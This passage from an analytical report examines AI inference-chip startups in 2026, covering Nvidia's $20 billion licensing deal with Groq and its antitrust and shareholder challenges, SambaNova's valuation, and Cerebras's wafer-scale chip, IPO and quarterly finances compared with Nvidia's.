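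Groq's shareholders received money much as they would have in a sale. Most were to be paid per share at the $20 billion valuation, with about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). According to the same article, about 90% of Groq's employees were expected to move to Nvidia, while 권 put the number of engineers who moved at 150 to 200. Those who moved got cash for the shares they had earned and Nvidia stock for the rest. Graphcore's employees, by contrast, had received nothing for their stock options when SoftBank bought the company.

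### Groq's technology in Nvidia's racks

Nvidia presented an inference processor with Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the licensing deal, and announced full production on 24 August. The product, Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of up to 256 chips that works alongside Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. The Rubin GPUs read the prompt and the Groq chips take over work on producing the answer, so each type of memory is used for the work it suits.

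The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, using a context of 100,000 tokens. Wheatley calls this a record. At one byte per parameter, a single H100 could produce at most 108 tokens a second on that model. But that compares one old GPU with a large installation, and the speed for one user is a poor guide to the cost per token. Nvidia claims the system is four times as responsive as rival platforms. The system's first announced customer is Nebius, which rents out AI computing.

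*Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq has joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme and plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which use technology Groq invented. Groq still sells inference, but it will depend on Nvidia for at least some of its hardware.

### Whether Nvidia acquired Groq

The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name" (Warren and Blumenthal, 2026). They accept that other companies may license the same technology, but think few would find it valuable now that the people who were improving it work for Nvidia. They also cite a federal rule under which authorities disregard any device a company uses to avoid its duty to notify them of a merger, and look at the substance of the transaction instead.

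Nvidia's accounts offer some support for this view. The company recorded the deal as a business combination, the category it would use for an acquisition, with $14.4 billion of goodwill. This does not settle the legal question, because accountants can treat a team and its technology as a business even if the buyer does not acquire the legal company.

One argument against calling the deal an acquisition is that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company, and antitrust law generally depends on a change of control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Groq still exists, can license its designs to others and runs its own service. Its engineers were free to change jobs. Stanciuc adds that all this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein,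 suggested that the structure "may keep the fiction of competition alive", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

The senators' argument is stronger on substance. Nvidia got the design, the designers and a product within months, and Groq went from building a rival chip to installing Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia does not own Groq, and a forecast that a company will be "acquired" normally means ownership. A strict grader would not count the deal as fulfilling the 2021 forecast, even if the forecast had no deadline.

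Nvidia had good reason to prefer a licence, since opposition from regulators had helped end its attempt to buy Arm. In September 2025 it had already spent over $900 million to license technology from the networking startup Enfabrica and hire its chief executive. Microsoft made a similar deal with the AI startup Inflection in 2024.

The US Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal shortly after it was announced and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It is examining whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources. Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".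 Stanciuc notes that this statement defends the result but doesn't explain the deal's structure.

### Former engineers sue Groq's board

On 2 October 2026, two former Groq engineers who had held shares in the company sued in Delaware. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* names Groq's directors and a former officer as the defendants, while 권 also lists Nvidia. The engineers allege that the board handed over the technology and workforce without a shareholder vote or a process designed to get the best price. They say this cost ordinary shareholders billions of dollars and left them with a shell.

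Part of their complaint is about tax. A licence fee is income for Groq, which owes corporate tax on it before it can pay out the rest. If Nvidia had bought the shares, the money would have gone straight to the shareholders. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion before deductions. The engineers also object to the Nvidia stock that some executives and employees received. Groq says the suit has no basis, that the deal brought considerable value to the company, its investors and its staff, and that it will fight the case.

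The engineers' and senators' arguments both rest on the claim that the deal was a sale in substance. But shareholders could have lost money on the deal even if it did not harm competition, and it could also have harmed competition without losing them money. A ruling in Delaware would therefore not decide the Justice Department's question.

### SambaNova's chip and its three kinds of memory

SambaNova approached the memory problem differently. A GPU usually runs a neural network as a series of separate steps, and often has to write the result of one step to memory and read it back for the next. SambaNova's software assigns successive steps to different parts of the chip and connects them, so that results pass directly from one part to the next. The company calls the chip a reconfigurable dataflow unit because the software can rearrange these connections for another model.

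The current chip, the SN50, has dozens of tiles that combine arithmetic circuits with SRAM. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, it uses three kinds of memory:

- SRAM in the tiles holds data that the chip is working on.
- HBM holds the parameters of the active model and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far so that the chip need not recalculate them.
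- DRAM, the ordinary memory used in most computers, holds other models that are not in use. The chip can load one of them into HBM within a few milliseconds.

This suits a business that switches between many models. It also avoids Groq's need for hundreds of chips, since SambaNova sells the SN50 in racks of 16. But the chip still has to read the parameters from HBM for every token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed, as it does for Nvidia's chips. Dataflow can only reduce the other reads and writes to memory, which brings the chip closer to that limit.

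SambaNova says the SN50 has more than three times the throughput of Nvidia's B200 and five times its top speed. Such comparisons depend heavily on how many chips each side uses and how many users share them. HBM is in short supply, which could limit how many chips SambaNova can build.

### Intel's failed purchase and the $11 billion valuation

Intel discussed buying SambaNova for about $1.6 billion before the startup's February 2026 funding round, but the talks collapsed, according to 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. The article gives no reason. The price was about 31% of SambaNova's 2021 valuation of $5.1 billion, so a sale would have met the price condition of the 2022 forecast of a distressed sale, but years too late.

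Lip-Bu Tan's two roles may have made agreement harder. He was both Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's executive chairman (Hess, 2026, *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference*). This gave him a conflict of interest over the price, and shareholders of either company could have objected to almost any figure. SambaNova's ability to raise money instead of selling may also have been an obstacle. In February it raised $350 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, a quarter more than the price under discussion with Intel, which took part in the round.

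On 8 July SambaNova announced $1 billion of new funding at an $11 billion valuation. The investment firm General Atlantic led the round, and Intel's venture arm, Vista Equity Partners and JPMorgan Chase joined it. *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) attributes the higher valuation to investors looking for alternatives to Nvidia. Intel had held about 9% of SambaNova before the round. At the new valuation, a 9% stake would be worth about $1 billion, more than 60% of what Intel had discussed paying for the whole company.

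As far as outsiders can tell, SambaNova's business had changed less than its valuation. It had a new chip and more orders. In June, Vista announced plans for a cloud company that would combine Intel processors, SambaNova chips and Nvidia GPUs. Rodrigo Liang, SambaNova's chief executive, said the plan came with $3.5 billion in revenue commitments. But Vista is an investor in SambaNova, and Intel is both an investor and a customer, so some of the demand comes from companies that profit when the valuation rises. SambaNova's revenue was not public in June.

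Nvidia's deal with Groq probably also helped, since it showed what a large buyer would pay for inference technology. In January one person told Fortune (2026) that it was hard to tell which startups had something significant and which were just rising with the market. Naveen Rao, who was starting a competing chip company, told the magazine that companies such as Groq and Cerebras were well placed but were still refining the same digital approach to computing.

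### GPUs for the prompt, SambaNova for the answer

SambaNova now promotes its chips for use alongside Nvidia's GPUs, no longer mainly as a replacement for them. The GPUs process the prompt (prefill) and SambaNova's chips generate the answer (decode). A customer can keep its GPUs and add SambaNova's racks, which is easier to sell than a complete change of hardware and software.

The GPU has to transfer the KV cache before decode can begin. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token at two bytes per number, so a 10,000-token prompt produces about 3.3 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second network link would send that in about 0.07 seconds. This delay is small in a long answer but matters more when the prompt is long and the answer is short.

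At the Supercomputing 2026 conference in November, Intel and SambaNova showed a version without Nvidia. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's D-Series GPUs handled prefill and SambaNova's SN50 chips handled decode, connected by standard Ethernet. The companies are targeting customers with existing air-cooled data centres. Intel can therefore use SambaNova's chips without owning the company. The joint system competes with Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which divides the work in much the same way but comes from a single supplier.

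### The 2023 forecast about inference chips

The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that a large AI company, such as OpenAI, would acquire a maker of inference chips. Inference has grown much as the report expected. The Groq deal is the closest match to the prediction's wording, but it came fourteen months after the deadline, and Nvidia is a chipmaker and did not buy the company.

OpenAI had held talks about using Groq's chips for some inference work. The talks ended after Nvidia announced its licence, according to press reports cited by Warren and Blumenthal, and OpenAI then agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. In June 2026 OpenAI also announced an inference chip designed with the chipmaker Broadcom, 董 reports. The chip fits the publishers' later wording, "acquires or builds", but the announcement came about twenty months after the forecast's deadline.

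## Cerebras goes public, and Nvidia's position in 2026

Groq needs hundreds of chips to hold a large model in fast memory, while Cerebras needs far fewer because each of its chips is about the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras is also the only one of the five companies to have gone public, so its published financial results can be compared directly with Nvidia's, which was impossible in 2021.

### A processor made from a whole wafer

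A chip factory prints many copies of a design onto a wafer and then saws them apart. The printing equipment exposes at most about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Cerebras's manufacturer, TSMC, prints the same block across the wafer and connects the blocks with wires over the gaps where the saw would normally cut. The current chip, the WSE-3, measures 462 square centimetres and has about 900,000 small cores. Cerebras says it is 58 times larger than the largest GPU.

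Dust and printing errors leave a few defects on every wafer. If they fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is

e^(−defects per square centimetre × area)

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, a GPU of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having no defects. A chip of 462 square centimetres would have about 46 defects, and its chance of having none is around one in a hundred billion billion. Cerebras therefore designs its chips to work despite defects. Each core covers only about a twentieth of a square millimetre, and the wafer has tens of thousands of spare cores. After testing a wafer, engineers set its connections to bypass the dead cores, so 46 defects disable about 46 cores.

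The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM divided among its cores, which together can read it at 21 petabytes a second, about 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, spread over two wafers, could produce 300,000 tokens a second for one user. According to Cerebras, Artificial Analysis measured 2,100 tokens a second on a Llama model of that size in October 2024. Other delays evidently limit the speed, probably including the time results take to travel between cores and wafers.

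That was still 16 times as fast as any GPU service known at the time. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at about 2,500 tokens a second on a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, while Nvidia reached just over 1,000 with Blackwell GPUs that it had tuned for the model. The two tests used different models, but they suggest that Nvidia can close much of the gap with a determined effort.

A wafer-sized chip is hard to cool. The complete machine, the CS-3, draws about 23 kilowatts, as much as 33 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and most of the heat comes from a square 21.5 centimetres wide. Cerebras pumps liquid through a metal plate pressed against the wafer. It also had to invent a flexible connector, because silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, and across a whole wafer the difference would damage ordinary joints.

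Large models make the design expensive. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs 23 wafers, before counting the KV cache. Six B200 GPUs could hold the same parameters in HBM. Like Groq, Cerebras therefore depends on customers who will pay extra for speed.

### From G42 to OpenAI

Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024. Its prospectus showed that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 was also due to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, examined that purchase while US politicians were worried about G42's past ties to Chinese companies.

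In 2023, the State of AI Report predicted at least one major stock market listing by an AI company within a year. Its scorecard gave the forecast a partial grade, worth half a point, because "Cerebras filed to IPO". Cerebras went public about nineteen months after the forecast's deadline.

The committee cleared G42's investment in March 2025, but Cerebras withdrew the filing that October. By then it had less need to raise money on the stock market. It had closed a $1 billion funding round in September, and it raised another $1 billion in January 2026, according to Cerebras.

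In January 2026 Cerebras also announced a contract with OpenAI. The contract has since grown, and Cerebras (2026) values it at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, measured by the power it draws. It gave Cerebras a well-known American customer in place of G42, but left the company just as dependent on a single buyer.

Cerebras went public in May 2026. It sold shares at $185, well above the range it had first proposed, and trading opened at $350, according to Morningstar's *Cerebras Systems Inc*. The company was worth roughly $45 billion at the offer price and $85 billion at the opening price, based on the number of shares implied by later press reports. Percentages in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) imply a high of about $390 on the first day of trading.

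*Cerebras’ May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the money raised at more than $5.5 billion, while the company reports $6.4 billion and calls the listing the largest ever for a semiconductor company. The banks that run a listing can usually buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price, which would account for the difference.

### A loss and a profit in the same quarter

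Cerebras's revenue from July to September 2026 was $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's regulatory filing. In the table, the 2025 figures for cloud services and the total are calculated from the growth rates.

| Revenue, $ million | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 96.8 | 68.9 | −29% |
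| Cloud and other services | 38.9 | 141.9 | +265% |
| Total | 135.7 | 210.8 | +55% |

Like Groq, Cerebras now earns most of its revenue by selling access to its own machines. Hardware sales are the part of its business that shrank, but Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, told analysts that long waits for GPUs create an opening for them in particular.

The company prefers another measure, "core" revenue, which rose 70% to $230.9 million. It differs mainly in how it treats warrants, which give their holders the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras issues warrants to major customers, and accounting rules treat their value as a discount on what those customers pay. Core revenue does not subtract that discount, which was $36.4 million in the quarter. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that core revenue also leaves out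 some pass-through revenue. The figures imply that this was about $16 million.

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the two measures. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Cerebras had narrowly missed analysts' revenue forecast of $214.7 million, while Wheatley reported that the company had beaten it. Wheatley's comparison is probably the right one, because Cerebras's own August guidance for the quarter was for core revenue of $214 million to $216 million.

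They also disagreed on whether Cerebras had made money. 24/7 Wall St. reported a loss of 67 cents a share, but Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million. The adjusted figure leaves out the warrants and $155.1 million of pay in the form of shares. Putting them back gives, in millions of dollars,

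29.8 − 155.1 − 36.4 = −161.7

This comes to a loss of 67 cents a share across roughly 242 million shares, so both reports were correct. Wheatley describes the 67-cent loss as excluding costs such as stock compensation, but the arithmetic works only if the loss includes them.

Even the adjusted profit probably came from interest, not from selling chips or computing time. The company's adjusted operating margin was −14%, a loss of about $32 million on revenue of $230.9 million, so about $62 million must have come from outside its operations. At 4% a year, $6.4 billion earns $64 million in interest a quarter.

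Cerebras also had a low gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. It was 20% in the quarter, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Nvidia's was 74.8%. Warrants and stock-based pay lower the Cerebras figure, and the company expects a core gross margin of 47% to 49% in the fourth quarter.

### Orders, electricity and Microsoft

At the end of September, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of signed orders it had yet to fulfil, more than 27 times the revenue it expects for 2026. Feldman said a significant part of this backlog comes from OpenAI. The OpenAI contract is worth more than $20 billion, so OpenAI probably accounts for at least three-quarters of the backlog unless Cerebras has already delivered much of that contract.

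Cerebras is late on its deliveries to OpenAI. Feldman blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power, not chip production. Cerebras has secured 700 megawatts of data centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, less than the 750 megawatts it has promised OpenAI, although that contract runs into 2028. Because Cerebras moved into cloud services, it has to secure data centre capacity itself, which a company that only sells chips can leave to its customers.

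Cerebras is adding other large customers. Amazon and Oracle have agreed to offer its inference through their clouds, and in November it announced a deal with Microsoft. Feldman expects the Microsoft deal to bring in revenue from the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026), but neither company has disclosed the deal's size. Wheatley suspects that all these deals are small, because Cerebras's backlog grew by only about $1 billion in the quarter. That may be true of the Amazon and Oracle deals, but Microsoft signed in October, after the quarter ended.

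Cerebras forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Its shares rose about 17% after the results, but a week later, on 20 November, they closed at $82.67 (Earnings Feed, *Cerebras Systems Inc*), less than half the offer price.

### Nvidia becomes a partner

On 1 December 2026 Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership. In their joint system, racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's CS-3 machines generate the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two, and response speed depends partly on how fast the network carries the KV cache between them, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026). Nvidia says some customers have begun installing the system. Cerebras's cloud is due to offer it by the end of the year. The companies have published no benchmarks or power figures and named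 no customers, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026).

Cerebras had made a similar agreement with AMD in July, in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts. AMD (2026) expected the system to be available in the second half of the year. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, contrasted AMD's partnership with the price of Nvidia's Groq deal. By December Nvidia had both Groq's technology and a partnership with Cerebras.

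Cerebras gains access to customers who already own Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia gives up little, because each joint system includes its GPUs and operators can switch them to other work when demand changes. The arrangement is an admission that some customers want faster answers than GPUs alone can give, but it also makes Cerebras, like SambaNova, more of an addition to Nvidia than a replacement for it.

Cerebras shares rose about 26% on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). That took them to about $126, still a third below the offer price, and valued the company at around $30 billion.

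### How large a challenge Cerebras is

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. This is about 510 times Cerebras's total revenue for the three months to the end of September, and about 466 times its core revenue.

The gap is also widening. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 110% in a year, twice as fast as Cerebras's total revenue, and is now 33 times what it was in the quarter that ended in January 2022. If Cerebras triples its revenue in 2027, its sales for the year will equal about two and a half days of Nvidia's at the current rate.

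Investors nevertheless expect more growth from Cerebras. Its shares trade at about 53 times the profit analysts expect over the next year, compared with about 10 times for Nvidia, according to Reuters. Nvidia's low figure suggests that investors doubt its profits will last. By 11 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen about 29% from their October peak, and Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that week. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company for now. The sales figures do not show startups taking Nvidia's customers.

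### The cloud companies' own chips

Google and Amazon are much larger competitors. Google designs Tensor Processing Units and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mostly for use in their own data centres. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's chips supplied much of the rest.

Epoch's figure is well below the share of nearly 90% that Gwennap gave Nvidia in 2021, but Gwennap was describing a market, while Epoch adds up the computing power of chips, including those that their designers keep for their own use. Nvidia's prices also raise its share of any measure based on sales. At a gross margin of 75%, hardware that costs $1 to make brings in $4 of revenue, while a chip that Google makes for its own use may bring in no sales revenue. So Nvidia's share of spending can stay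 very high even while Google and Amazon supply a large part of the world's computing capacity.

These companies still buy from Nvidia. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google's cloud was among the first to receive Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. However, sales to all other data centre customers grew faster, by 195% in a year. Few of those customers could design their own chips.

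In October 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position. A year later it graded the forecast a hit because competitors had not taken significant share. For startups, the grade was clearly right and still would be today. The grade is more debatable if "challengers" includes Google and Amazon. The forecast did not define "challengers" or "meaningful dent".

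### What investors in the challengers earned

In the same 2024 edition, Benaich and his colleagues compared investing in Nvidia's startup challengers with buying Nvidia shares. Investors had put about $6 billion into the startups since 2016, and those stakes were worth $31 billion, five times the original investment. The same money put into Nvidia shares on the same dates would have been worth $120 billion, twenty times the original investment.

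The table compares the money that four of the five companies have raised, including the proceeds of Cerebras's listing, with their latest values. Mythic is missing because it has not published a valuation.

| Company | Money raised | Latest value | Value per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | about $9.1 billion | about $30 billion (share price, December 2026) | $3.30 |
| Groq | about $3.3 billion | $20 billion (reported value of the Nvidia deal) | $6.10 |
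| SambaNova | over $2.3 billion | $11 billion (funding round, July 2026) | up to $4.80 |
| Graphcore | over $710 million | about $600 million (reported sale price) | $0.80 |

Together the four raised about $15.5 billion and are worth about $62 billion, or four times as much. That multiple overstates investors' gains, since founders and employees own part of each company and SambaNova's value exists only on paper. Returns also varied widely depending on when people invested. People who bought Cerebras shares at the offer price have lost about a third of their money, while those who invested in 2021, when the company was worth $4 billion, have done well.

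To fully update the Nvidia side of the comparison, we would need its share price on the date of every funding round. But the gap has very probably narrowed, because investors put in nearly $10 billion of the $15.5 billion after August 2025. Nvidia was already one of the most valuable companies in the world by then, and its shares have not come close to rising twentyfold since.

Investors are willing to back AI chip startups again. Fractile was valued at $7 billion in November 2026, before it had a commercial chip. In October 2021, SambaNova, the most valuable of the five companies, was worth about $5 billion and was already selling its systems.
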